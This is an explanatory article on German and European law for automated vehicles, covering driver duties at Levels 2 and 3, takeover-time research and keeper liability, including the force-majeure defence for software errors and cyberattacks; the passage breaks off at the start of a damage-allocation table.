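# Automated vehicles in German and European law: who is liable, and how the vehicle may decide

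## How did the German debate on the legal consequences of vehicle automation begin?

Automated vehicles are cars, vans and buses with an on-board system that can steer, brake and accelerate for part or all of a journey. Road traffic law developed for a human driver who watches the road, chooses the speed and is responsible for mistakes. When a system takes over those tasks, lawmakers and courts must decide who pays for an accident and whether anyone should be punished for it. Engineers need to know which manoeuvres they may program for situations where someone will be hurt whatever the vehicle does. Germany took up these questions early. In *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) names Germany and France as Europe's pioneers because they were the first countries to pass laws for vehicles that can operate without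 a driver.

### Who can be liable

After a road accident in Germany, an injured person can look to four parties, and each answers on a different ground.

- The driver is liable for fault under section 18 of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG). The court presumes the fault, and the driver has to prove that he or she took proper care.
- The keeper (Halter) is the person or firm that uses the vehicle on its own account and controls its use. Under section 7 StVG the keeper is liable without any fault, for the danger that a motor vehicle creates simply by being in operation (the operational risk, or Betriebsgefahr).
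- The manufacturer is liable for a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety people have a right to expect.
- The insurer is liable because its policy covers both keeper and driver, and the injured person can claim from it directly.

The keeper escapes liability only in cases of force majeure, which do not include a failure of the vehicle's own electronics. So a bystander run over by an automated car can normally claim compensation, whether a person or the system was driving. Most of the German debate instead concerns what the driver may do while the system drives, and who should bear the cost once the insurer has paid.

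### The 2012 report and its invented cars

The discussion took shape with *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* ("Legal consequences of increasing vehicle automation"), a report by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues (2012) that the Federal Highway Research Institute (Bundesanstalt für Straßenwesen, BASt) published in January 2012. The group knew of no earlier attempt to assess these consequences.

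Tom Michael Gasser of BASt led the group and wrote the report with fourteen others. Arne Bartels supplied the technical groundwork. Clemens Arzt, Jana Eier and Simone Ruth-Schumacher assessed the regulatory and registration law, and the lawyer Wolfgang Vogt covered product liability and road traffic liability. Their separate studies make up Parts 2 to 4 and reflect only their own opinions. Part 1, the relevant part here, sets out what the whole group agreed on. BASt also published Part 1 in English, as Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*.

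The group did its main work in 2010, when Google's automated cars in California were in the news and the Technical University of Braunschweig was testing a research car called Leonie on the city's ring road, with a safety driver ready to intervene. The group thought carmakers could already build a car that steers and brakes by itself under constant supervision, at least for simple settings such as motorways. It saw no prospect yet of full automation on public roads, and cited one presentation in which it was not expected before 2050.

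The group wrote descriptions of four fictional systems because no such cars existed yet. Whether a driver breaches a duty depends on what the system leaves for the driver to do, and the word "automated" does not specify that. All four systems ran on a motorway in the same speed range, so they differed in how the work was divided between driver and system. Motorways also seemed a plausible place for a first launch because their layout is uniform and they are free of pedestrians and cyclists.

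The "motorway assistant" steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch constantly and correct it immediately when necessary. The "motorway chauffeur" lets the driver stop watching. When it approaches a limit, it issues a takeover request, which tells the driver to resume control within a set time. It detects all its limits but still needs a driver who responds, because it cannot always reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state a vehicle can reach on its own (usually a standstill in a suitable place). The "motorway pilot" also issues takeover requests, but if nobody responds, it brakes to a standstill by itself. The fourth system, an emergency stop system, acts only if the driver faints or falls asleep. It then stops the car, on the hard shoulder if possible.

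Gasser and colleagues acknowledged that real products would mix several degrees of automation, and that their legal conclusions strictly apply only to the systems in the scenarios. They assumed that the conclusions would also apply to similar designs, allowing for differences in detail.

Engineers and officials now mostly use another scale, the six levels defined by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

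| BASt degree and scenario | What remains for the driver | Nearest SAE level | Term in the StVG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver only | Everything | 0 | None |
| Assisted | Steering or speed control, and constant watching | 1 | None |
| Partial automation (motorway assistant) | Constant watching, readiness to take over at any moment | 2 | None |
| High automation (motorway chauffeur) | Taking over on request | 3, "conditional automation" | "Highly or fully automated" |
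| Full automation (motorway pilot) | Nothing essential to safety while the system drives | 4, "high automation" | "Autonomous", within approved areas |
| No counterpart | Nothing, wherever a competent human could drive | 5, "full automation" | None |

"High" and "full" automation mean different things in different classifications and laws. "High automation" means Level 3 to the BASt group and Level 4 to SAE. "Full automation" is close to Level 4 in the BASt scheme and is Level 5 in SAE's. In the StVG, "highly or fully automated" covers only Level 3, while the European Commission's type-approval regulation of 2022 applies "fully automated" to Level 4. The StVG's phrase dates from 2017, when its drafters worked from a five-step scale by a round table at the transport ministry and meant its top two steps.

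Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. The paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages translates Level 4 as "Hochautomatisierung" (high automation) in a table, then equates it with "vollautomatisiert" (fully automated) in a later heading. A government bill of January 2026 would replace the StVG's phrase with "automated driving", but it was still a draft when the research service finished its paper on 28 May 2026. The SAE numbers are the safer guide, and the BASt terms are useful only for following the 2012 report.

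### What the group concluded

The group began with the rules of conduct in the Road Traffic Regulations (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, StVO), Germany's highway code. Section 1 requires constant caution and consideration, and section 3 forbids driving too fast to control the vehicle. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 international treaty, contains a similar idea of control.

Partial automation fitted these rules. A driver using the motorway assistant still watches the road and can override the system at any time. If the assistant follows the car ahead too closely, the driver has to step in, much as with adaptive cruise control. The group also found no ban on car drivers taking both hands off the wheel, since the express prohibition applies only to cyclists and motorcyclists. Hands-off driving could still breach the duty of caution in dense traffic or in the narrow lanes of a construction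 site. However, a technical rule, the United Nations regulation on steering equipment, required automatic steering to switch itself off at little more than 10 km/h, which ruled out a motorway assistant until it was amended.

The code itself was an obstacle to the chauffeur and the pilot. These systems are worth their cost only if the driver may look away, and a driver who looks away has given up control. The group also argued that, in both civil and criminal law, an action requires conduct controlled by the will. A driver who is not looking cannot form a will about the specific situation on the road, so what the car then does is not the driver's act. Nor is it the driver's omission, because nobody can decide against intervening in a situation they do not perceive. During that time, there is no human to whom the rules of conduct apply, and the rules do not bind the machine. The group concluded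 that using either system was incompatible with German law as it stood, since a driver who relied on it completely would breach his or her duties.

The group used appeal-court rulings on gross negligence to judge how long a driver may look away from the road. One concerned a piece of chewing gum that had fallen inside the car, and another concerned a driver who turned towards the back at 120 km/h. By the standard of such rulings, a driver clearly could not ignore the road for a whole stretch of motorway.

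How serious the conflict was depended on the system. With the chauffeur, safety depends on a person taking over in time, so a rule that keeps the driver attentive has a purpose. The pilot can stop safely without help, and the group observed that the law demanded much more of its driver than safety required. A legislature could therefore relax the rule for the pilot without misgivings, but it had to know how well people take over before doing the same for the chauffeur.

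On liability, Gasser and colleagues found much less to change. The keeper's liability could stay as it was for every degree of automation, because operational risk has always included technical failures as well as driving errors, and the keeper of an automated car still brings it into traffic, pays for it and benefits from it. Liability insurance could also stay as it was. Insurers at the time usually treated cars with such systems as special vehicles and either excluded them or charged extra, but the group expected ordinary policies to cover them once the law permitted their use.

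The group found the rules on the driver's liability less suitable for unmonitored driving. These rules presume that the driver caused the crash by carelessness, which makes little sense if the law allows the driver to stop monitoring. The driver could still avoid liability by proving that the system was in control at the time. That proof might fail, but the group accepted this risk because the insurance also covers the driver.

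The largest change was for manufacturers. With a partially automated car, much depends on what buyers believe it can do, and manuals and advertising shape that belief. The group urged manufacturers to present such cars clearly enough that nobody would mistake them for more capable ones. Once the driver no longer has to monitor the system, damage during automated driving would point to a product defect, unless the fault lay with another road user or with a driver who had overridden the system or ignored a takeover request.

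The group treated the emergency stop system separately. It required the state of the art, rejecting the argument that a manufacturer could hardly do wrong by fitting such a system because even a crude one is better than an unconscious driver in an uncontrolled car. But it demanded less of the emergency stop than of the chauffeur or the pilot, because nobody gives up the wheel in reliance on an emergency stop. If the car drifted out of its lane where the markings were missing, the manufacturer would not be liable as long as no better solution was ready for use. The keeper would be liable for damage that the stopping or stationary car caused. The driver would be liable only if he or she had reason to expect the loss of consciousness.

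All of this rested on the group's assumption that automation would prevent many times more accidents than it would add, because human error causes most accidents. The group illustrated this with a sketch but had no data from automated cars to support it. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, now reports in *Servus München* (2026) that its vehicles had 16 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 350 million autonomous kilometres. These are the company's own figures from the places it already serves, none of them in Germany, but they point in the direction the group expected.

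The group also foresaw that the public and the courts might give more weight to the few accidents caused by automation alone than to the many it prevented. The group worried that this could keep useful technology off the road, and suggested looking back at the dispute over compulsory seat belts.

### The questions it left to others

Most of the gaps that the group listed concern human behaviour:

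- For partial automation, researchers had to find out how a driver stays aware of the traffic with so little to do, and whether someone with hands off the wheel copes with a sudden obstacle as well as a conventional driver. The group also wanted technology that monitors the driver.
- For high automation, nobody knew how much time counts as "sufficient lead time" for a takeover, which side activities leave a driver alert enough, or how a system could notice in time that attention was fading. The handover itself needed a closer legal assessment.
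- For full automation and the emergency stop, engineers still had to describe what a minimal risk condition is in different situations, and which manoeuvres lead to it.

The lead time matters most for the law, because both the chauffeur scenario and the finding that a driver who is not monitoring the system is not at fault depend on the driver getting enough of it. The group could not quantify it. In 2026, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages described the lead time at Level 3 as usually a few seconds.

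The list also included practical measures: better lane markings, continuous hard shoulders, more reliable traffic information and game fences along the motorways. These would help automated cars, and most would help other road users too. The group saw no need for special driver training for the time being, and preferred systems that people could operate intuitively. It did not examine criminal liability, and it left lawyers, engineers and accident researchers to take up later what it called "philosophical questions" about accepting the harm that automation causes.

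### The statutes that followed

Five years passed before the Bundestag dealt with the conflict between high automation and the driver's duties. The main steps since then are these:

- 2017: new sections 1a to 1c and 63a StVG admitted Level 3 systems and settled how driver and system work together.
- 2021: the Act on Autonomous Driving added sections 1d to 1l StVG, which allow Level 4 vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved.
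- 2022: the federal government issued the detailed ordinance on approving and operating Level 4 vehicles, the AFGBV. In the same year the European Commission opened EU type approval to Level 4 systems, though only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.
- 2025: the ordinance on remote driving (StVFernLV) permitted a person outside the vehicle to steer it from a distance.

This order follows the group's scale upwards, from the chauffeur to vehicles with no one at the wheel, but the market has not developed in that order.

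### What drives on German roads

The motorway chauffeur did go on sale. By April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA) had approved two Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot could drive at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand motorway lane behind another vehicle, and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 could drive at up to 60 km/h. Each cost about €6,000 extra. Nobody has published how many cars have them.

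Both manufacturers then returned to Level 2 systems, which the driver must watch. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz presented a new S-Class without Level 3, at least for the time being, and early that year BMW announced that it would remove the option from its 7 Series. According to press reports collected by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, both companies did so because costs were high and demand was low, and BMW added that customers could use the system only in a narrow range of situations.

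The law may have contributed. A 2022 study by Udo Steininger of the network innocam.NRW, summarised by the research service, listed possible legal reasons why Level 3 had not caught on: drivers could still be liable, the statute contained no rules on testing the systems, and manufacturers had little interest in a car they could sell with this feature only in Germany. In 2026, however, the manufacturers themselves gave commercial reasons, and nothing suggests that a more lenient liability rule alone would have saved the product.

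Level 4 is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the KBA knew of no vehicle in Germany with a regular Level 4 operating permit. It had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or 4. About 15 pilot projects were running with buses and shuttles in public transport. In September the lawyer Baran Kizilirmak still described Level 4 services as mostly tests and pilots. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that German law does not forbid robotaxis, but a commercial service needs an approval for the vehicle, an approved operating area, registration for the road and a passenger transport licence. Kizilirmak sees the slow start as the natural result of a system that puts proof of safety before rapid growth.

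The most advanced German project is in Hamburg, where MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, began offering rides in self-driving electric vans to selected, pre-registered residents on 15 July 2026 (trend, *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen*, 2026). The rides are free, and a safety operator travels in each van (Popa, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, 2026). Volkswagen plans to start series production of the van, the ID. Buzz AD, in Hannover in 2027 (Walsroder Zeitung, *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen*, 2026). Hamburg's transport authority also invited eight robotaxi providers to talks on 4 November 2026 about who may operate in the city and on what terms (Nahverkehr Hamburg, *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern*).

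Foreign companies plan to run robotaxis in Munich. Waymo announced on 25 August 2026 that it would first drive its cars there manually and map the streets, then test them with trained specialists behind the wheel. It aimed to open a public service towards the end of 2027, but was still discussing the necessary approvals with the authorities. A month later, Herger (2026), in *First Waymo Spotted in Munich*, shared a photograph of one of the cars in a city tunnel, with a safety driver on board. Abendzeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Momenta is also bringing robotaxis to the city, while BMW, which is based there, says it prefers to concentrate on private cars.

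Tesla wants to build its Cybercab robotaxi near Berlin and invest heavily there, according to *Fragen & Antworten*, published by the trade magazine Autohaus on 17 November 2026. Even with a factory there, Tesla would need the same approvals as Waymo to run a driverless Cybercab service in Germany.

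## What does the driver still answer for while the system drives?

A driver in Germany is liable for fault, which section 18 StVG presumes whenever the keeper is liable under section 7. The injured person only has to show who was driving and that the vehicle's operation caused the harm. To avoid liability, the driver must then prove that he or she took the care that traffic requires. The injured person can also claim under section 823 of the Civil Code, where they must prove the driver's carelessness but the statutory caps on section 18 claims do not apply.

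The 2017 reform did not change this arrangement, as the reinsurer Gen Re observed. Section 18 therefore applies the same rule to every car with a driver, but what a careful driver would have been doing at the moment of the accident depends on the level of automation.

### Level 2: watching is the driver's job

At Level 2, a careful driver watches the road and corrects the system. According to the official evaluation of the 2017 rules, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, driver assistance systems do not meet the technical conditions that would allow a driver to turn away from the traffic, so a driver who does so with only such a system running can still be negligent. Because Mercedes-Benz and BMW have gone back to Level 2, this standard applies to most people who buy a new car with automated steering.

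Suppose a Level 2 car follows an old lane marking into a roadworks barrier while the driver looks at a phone. The system's mistake does not excuse the driver, whose job was to correct such mistakes. To rebut the presumption, the driver would have to prove that an attentive person could not have prevented the crash either. This may be possible if the car brakes hard or steers sharply for no reason, leaving no time to react. A driver who proves this is not liable, but the keeper still is. A product name that exaggerates what the system can do may count against the manufacturer, but it is a weak defence for a driver whose manual requires constant attention.

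The better-known German rulings concern simpler equipment. In 2007 the Munich local court held that a driver may not rely on a parking aid alone and must check for obstacles in person. In March 2020 the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe ruled on the case of a Tesla driver who had used a touchscreen menu to change the wiper interval in heavy rain. The driver looked at the screen, left the road and hit a sign and several trees. The court upheld a €200 fine and a one-month driving ban. It treated the built-in screen like any other electronic device, which a driver may operate only with a brief glance suited to the road, traffic and weather.

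Neither case involved a car that was steering itself, so they are only indirect authority for Level 2, but their reasoning applies to it fairly easily. The Karlsruhe court did not excuse the driver even though the manufacturer had designed the car so that a necessary wiper control took several steps to reach. A court this strict is unlikely to accept as a defence that the car was steering if the driver still had to watch it.

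### How the Vienna Convention made room for the system

Before Germany could relax the driver's duty to watch, it had to deal with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times and must minimize activities other than driving. Article 13 also requires the driver to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances. When the convention was drafted in 1968, its drafters had no reason to consider whether a machine could meet these requirements.

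The first amendment added a paragraph 5bis to Article 8. It deems systems that influence how a vehicle is driven compatible with the driver's duty of control if they conform to the international technical rules for vehicles (in practice, the United Nations regulations) or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment took effect for Germany on 23 March 2016, and sections 1a and 1b StVG followed on 21 June 2017. Until then, according to a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2018), it was legally doubtful whether anyone could use a Level 3 system.

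Paragraph 5bis settled the question of control but left in place the requirement for a driver and the rule on the driver's other activities. The UN forum responsible for the treaty has interpreted that rule to allow the driver to do other things while a system performs the driving task, as long as these activities do not prevent the driver from responding to a takeover request and are consistent with the system's prescribed use. German law on Level 3 has much the same structure.

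Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, went further. It deems the requirement of a driver satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on its operation. This applies only in the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so the article does not permit a driverless shuttle that is lawful in Hamburg to drive in Denmark. The article changes little for the Level 3 driver, since German law still treats that person as the driver. Both provisions bind states. They permitted Germany to change its rules on care, but a driver who has caused an accident must rely on the StVG for a defence.

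### What sections 1a and 1b allow

Section 1a permits the use of a Level 3 system only if the driver uses it as intended. The intended use follows from the manufacturer's description of the system. In an example from the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a driver who switches on a motorway system on a country road is not using it as intended and gets none of the freedoms that follow.

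The system must also qualify. Under section 1a(2) it has to

- steer, accelerate and brake by itself once the driver has activated it,
- obey the traffic rules while it does so,
- let the driver override it or switch it off at any time,
- recognise when the driver needs to take control,
- tell the driver so, perceptibly and with enough time in reserve, and
- warn the driver about any use that contradicts the system description.

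Under section 1a(4), which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces in its pre-2026 wording, anyone who activates such a system and uses it to control the vehicle is the driver, even without steering in person. This resolves a doubt that Gasser and colleagues raised in 2012, when they argued that what the car does unwatched is not the driver's act. That person therefore needs a licence, has to stay within the alcohol limit, and remains subject to the presumption in section 18.

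Section 1b(1) allows the driver to turn away from both the traffic and the controls, but the driver must remain "wahrnehmungsbereit" (ready to perceive) enough to meet the duties in section 1b(2) at any time. The driver may therefore read, but may not sleep or climb into the back seat.

The driver must resume control without delay when the system requests it, or when the driver recognises, or must recognise because of evident circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist. In German civil law, "without delay" has the settled meaning of "without culpable hesitation", which allows the driver the seconds that a careful person needs.

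### What the Fifth Act changed

The wording of these sections changed in 2026. In its *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), the Bundesregierung proposed the switch to plain "automated" because the old phrase no longer matched international usage. Richard Damm, the president of the KBA, welcomed the change before the transport committee, arguing in his *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026) that common definitions would make approvals easier for authorities and cheaper for industry.

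The bill is now law. The Bundestag passed it on 26 March 2026, and the amendments recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) do not change sections 1a and 1b. The Bundesrat consented on 8 May, in its decision of the same title (2026). The parliamentary research service's paper of 28 May still treats the act as a draft, although both chambers had approved it. The act took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Denner's *Points trading banned* (2026).

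The act makes no substantive change to the rights and duties of someone using a Level 3 system, or to the presumption of fault. Drivers in general will notice other parts of the act more. Pappelbaum (2026) explains in *Neue Verjährungsfrist für Bußgeldbescheide ab 1. Juli 2026* that the authorities now have six months instead of three to pursue a traffic offence. This also applies to a Level 2 driver caught with a phone. The act also bans deceiving the authorities about who committed an offence that carries penalty points, with fines of up to €30,000. The government had wanted to fine only those who do this commercially, but the Bundestag removed that restriction.

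### The siren and the burst tyre

The driver's duty to act on a takeover request is fairly clear, but the duty to act without one is harder to apply, because a driver who may lawfully look away must still notice that something is wrong.

A driver is answering email on the car's central screen while the system drives along a motorway. An ambulance approaches from behind with its siren on, and other road users must clear the way at once. Whether the driver has to take over depends first on the system. If the manufacturer designed it to detect emergency vehicles and either make way or issue a takeover request, the ambulance does not by itself end the intended use, and the driver can normally wait. If the system description leaves emergency vehicles to the driver, the siren ends the intended use and the driver must take over.

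The driver must also have had reason to notice. A siren directly behind the car is loud enough for a driver who is reading to notice. A driver who misses it because of noise-cancelling headphones is in a weaker position, since wearing them arguably breaches the duty to stay ready to perceive. The case is harder when the driver is playing music at an ordinary volume in a well-insulated car. A court could reasonably decide either way, and under section 18 any remaining doubt counts against the driver.

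When a tyre bursts, the bang, the vibration and the pull to one side are evident to any driver, and one who goes on typing is at fault. But if the car leaves its lane within a second, any hesitation did not cause the damage, because even a careful driver could not have regained control in time. If the only sign of a slow puncture is a small warning light on the instrument panel, a driver reading email has no evident reason to look there. The system should recognise the problem and request a takeover.

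There are also errors that only a person watching the road could catch. Suppose the system misses a temporary speed limit because a lorry hid the sign. The ride feels normal, nobody sounds a horn, and the driver is allowed to look away. If this counted as an evident circumstance, drivers would have to watch the road after all. Repeated honking from other drivers would be evident, as would the car braking to a stop on an empty road.

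### Does the second duty take the freedom back?

Critics have argued since the 2017 bill that drivers cannot know what the law requires of them. The consumer federation vzbv objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill defined neither a "timely" takeover request nor "intended use". It wanted the law to prescribe technical measures that keep drivers within the intended use. In comments that the Deutscher Bundestag printed in 2017, the Bundesrat asked for a review of the form in which manufacturers must state the intended use, and of which manufacturer statements drivers, as technical laypeople, may rely on.

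The siren case shows that the drafting problem has practical consequences. The driver's duty depends on what the system can handle, and only the manufacturer knows that in detail. A driver who has skimmed a long manual, or rented the car that morning, may not know whether the system can respond to an ambulance or the driver must.

The sharper objection is that drivers have to keep watching to know when they must stop looking away. The road safety council DVR came close to accepting this as the legal position in *Psychologische Anforderungen an die Nutzung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2022). It wrote that automation does not release people from constant monitoring as long as they remain drivers under the StVG. It added that the technical division of tasks between car and driver does not reflect how psychologically demanding the driver's remaining task is.

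The DVR's first statement goes too far as a reading of the statute. Section 1b(1) expressly allows the driver to turn away from the traffic, and a duty of constant monitoring would make that sentence pointless. The word "evident" limits the duty to signs that a person who is awake but occupied with something else could not help noticing, and the driver need not look for them. This argument is convincing for the burst tyre and the hidden speed sign, but less so for everything in between, where a judge decides afterwards what was evident and the driver bears the burden of proof. The DVR's second point, about psychology, stands however one reads the law, and researchers have tested part of it.

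### How long people need to take over

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people travel at motorway speed under automation and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds when they had no other task and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Response times varied widely, and the slowest was more than 25 seconds.

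In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover during the experiment. They were slower when using a handheld device or doing a task that occupied their eyes, and when the takeover request was only visual or absent.

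A driver can have their hands on the wheel without knowing what is going on, however. Vogelpohl, Vollrath and colleagues studied this for the German insurers' accident research unit in *Übergabe von hochautomatisiertem Fahren zu manueller Steuerung* (2016), measuring how long it took until 90 per cent of strongly distracted drivers had completed each step of taking over. They had first looked at the road after three to four seconds and switched off the automation after seven to eight, but they had first checked the mirror and the speed display only after 12 to 15 seconds. For several seconds, then, many of them were steering a car without knowing what was beside it or how fast they were going.

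The technical rules allow for some of this. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, a system that has requested a takeover must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. At 95 km/h, the top speed of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a car covers about 260 metres in that time. Ten seconds is ample for the average participant in these experiments but short for the slowest, and many distracted drivers have not yet looked in the mirror by then.

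These studies predate the sale of Level 3 cars in Germany. Their participants also knew they were in an experiment and that a takeover request would probably come. Someone two hours into a real journey might well be slower, though a real risk of injury could speed people up. The figures are more useful for showing the order of events and how much people differ than for setting a number of seconds for a court to apply.

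### What the delay means for fault

German civil law judges negligence by the objective standard of what a careful driver would have managed in the same situation, so a driver cannot plead that he or she is personally slow. Experiments indicate that an ordinary careful driver who has been reading may take six seconds to respond to a takeover request, and no court should treat those seconds as culpable hesitation. A driver who finishes writing an email before responding cannot make this argument. The court will often be able to tell which happened from the recorded times of the request and the takeover.

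Fault is harder to judge when a driver responds quickly but steers badly. For example, a driver might take over after three seconds, swerve round a stationary car and hit a motorcyclist in the next lane. The Braunschweig results suggest that this is a predictable mistake for someone who has just looked up. German courts do not treat a wrong reaction to a sudden danger as negligent if the driver could not have foreseen the danger and did not cause it. A Level 3 driver can only partly rely on this, because takeover requests are foreseeable and the driver is supposed to be ready for them. It would still be wrong to judge the swerve as though the driver had been watching that lane for the past minute. If the system left too little time for a careful person to understand the situation, it did not provide the time reserve that section 1a requires, and the question becomes whether the manufacturer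 is liable.

The driver deserves more time when the system makes no request to take over, because the driver must first recognize a siren or a vibration as a reason to act. The meta-analysis found that people are slower without a clear signal. The period for taking over "without delay" can sensibly begin only once the circumstances have become evident to someone in the driver's position. If it began at the first faint siren, the driver would be held to the Level 2 standard.

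## Who is liable to the victim when nobody was driving?

A pedestrian hit by a vehicle that was driving itself can claim from the vehicle's keeper under section 7 StVG, usually by writing to the keeper's insurer. If a Level 3 car hits the pedestrian while its driver is lawfully reading email, the driver may avoid liability by proving that a careful person could not have intervened in time. A driverless shuttle has no driver to sue. Germany has held keepers liable without fault since 1909, and the legislature kept the rule when it admitted Level 3 systems in 2017 and Level 4 vehicles in 2021.

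### What the injured person has to show

Section 7(1) requires the keeper to pay when the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. The injured person must identify the keeper and prove both the harm and its connection to the vehicle's operation. Nobody has to find out whether the software was defective, or whether a person or the system was steering.

Courts identify the keeper by looking at who pays the running costs and who decides when and where the vehicle goes. The keeper of a robotaxi is normally the service's operator. A passenger who books a twenty-minute ride does not become the keeper, but someone who leases a car for three years usually does.

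The list of harms leaves out purely financial loss. If a stalled shuttle blocks a street and a bakery loses a morning's trade, the bakery cannot claim compensation under section 7.

Courts read "in operation" broadly. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) applied section 7 to a car that caught fire in an underground garage because of a technical fault. Section 7 can also apply without a collision. A vehicle's mere presence nearby is not enough, but if a shuttle brakes to a halt across a cycle lane and a cyclist falls while swerving round it, the shuttle's operation has contributed to the fall.

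Diestel argues in *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, a doctoral thesis on Level 5 vehicles, that even a vehicle that never makes a mistake creates an operational risk, because the concept covers more than the driving system's errors. It also covers accidents triggered by people who are not legally responsible, such as a small child who runs into the road. A heavy vehicle moving at speed can kill that child however good its software is.

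Section 8 StVG has long exempted motor vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h from keeper liability. The exemption would have covered many early shuttles, but the 2021 act withdrew it for Level 4 vehicles while they drive themselves. The legislature is now narrowing it for electric scooters too. *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the government proposed keeper liability for scooters so that injured people could claim more easily, and Autohaus' *Unfälle* reports that the Bundestag has passed the bill.

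### Why a software error is not force majeure

Until 2002 a keeper could avoid liability by proving that even an extremely careful driver could not have avoided the accident. Since then only force majeure has been a defence against claims by pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. Force majeure requires an extraordinary cause from outside the vehicle's operation that nobody could have prevented, even with the utmost reasonable care.

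A software error fails the first condition. If the system mistakes a white lorry for bright sky, the cause lies within the vehicle, just as it does when a brake hose bursts. This is true even if the keeper could not have known about the error. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages and Diestel agree on this point, and their view is hard to dispute.

A cyberattack is different because a stranger causes it from outside. In Diestel's view, an unavoidable attack during a journey generally counts as force majeure. If the attacker takes control for a longer period, section 7(3) may apply instead. It makes anyone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent liable in the keeper's place. The keeper remains liable as well if their own fault made the unauthorised use possible, for example because they ignored a security update for months.

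This defence is probably narrower than it looks. An event that happens often is not extraordinary, so if attacks on vehicles became common, keepers would have to accept them as an ordinary risk of operation. The defence is also harder to rely on at Level 4, because the StVG requires the vehicle to protect its radio links and to enter a minimal risk condition when someone gains unauthorised access to them. A vehicle that keeps driving under a hacker's control has arguably failed in a function the law requires, and that failure comes from inside the vehicle. No German court has had to decide the point.

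If the defence succeeds, the victim loses the claim against the keeper and the easiest way to claim from the insurer. The attacker will often be untraceable or unable to pay. The victim would then have to claim against the manufacturer and prove a security defect, or apply to the compensation fund for road accident victims, which can pay when someone has deliberately used a vehicle to cause harm.

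Diestel considers it practically impossible for the vehicle itself to make an unauthorised drive, since the keeper knows what the vehicle can do and has to agree to its driving alone.

### Is the keeper still the right person?

Critics of keeper liability argue that, with automated cars, it falls on someone who can reduce the risk only by not using the car. While the keeper of a conventional car drives it or chooses who does, a private keeper of an automated car chooses very little. The manufacturer writes the software, decides how cautiously the car approaches a crossing, and can change that overnight with an update.

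The objection is correct about control, but liability under section 7 has never depended on control over the particular accident. A keeper who lends a car to a friend is liable for the friend's mistakes, and a keeper whose steering fails is liable even if no garage could have found the fault. Keepers are liable because they bring the vehicle into traffic and benefit from it, as Gasser and colleagues argued in 2012. Diestel agrees that the keeper remains the right person to hold liable, even when the vehicle needs no driver.

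For the victim, the stronger argument for holding the keeper liable is practical. The victim can use the number plate to identify the keeper and insurer within days, while experts may need years to find out which line of code or which supplier's sensor failed. The victim should not have to wait that long, and the insurer can still try to recover the money from the manufacturer later. There is a separate dispute about whether such recourse works well enough or the manufacturer should be liable in the keeper's place.

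Keepers can also be liable for fault under section 823 of the Civil Code. Diestel argues that this provision requires keepers of autonomous vehicles to maintain the software as well as the hardware, and to instruct the people who use the vehicle. Diestel also considers treating the vehicle as a "digital" assistant, which would make the keeper liable for its mistakes as an employer is for those of staff under section 831. This would achieve almost nothing, because employers avoid liability if they show that they selected their staff carefully. A keeper selects the vehicle only once, when buying it, so anyone who had bought an approved model would normally have a defence.

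### When two vehicles collide

If an automated vehicle injures a pedestrian, its keeper pays in full unless the pedestrian was also at fault. Children under ten are generally not responsible for their part in an accident with a motor vehicle. When two motor vehicles collide, each keeper is liable for the other's loss, and section 17 StVG divides the damage according to how much each side contributed to it.

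Suppose a driverless shuttle brakes hard on a city street because it has mistaken a plastic bag for an obstacle, and a car following too closely runs into it. The collision causes €30,000 of damage to the shuttle and €12,000 to the car, and it injures a shuttle passenger, whose compensation comes to €9,000. The traffic code requires the driver behind to keep enough distance for a sudden stop, but it also forbids the vehicle in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. A court might assign two thirds of the responsibility to the car and one third to the shuttle.

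| Loss | Amount | Borne by the car's side (two thirds) | Borne by the shuttle's side (one third) |
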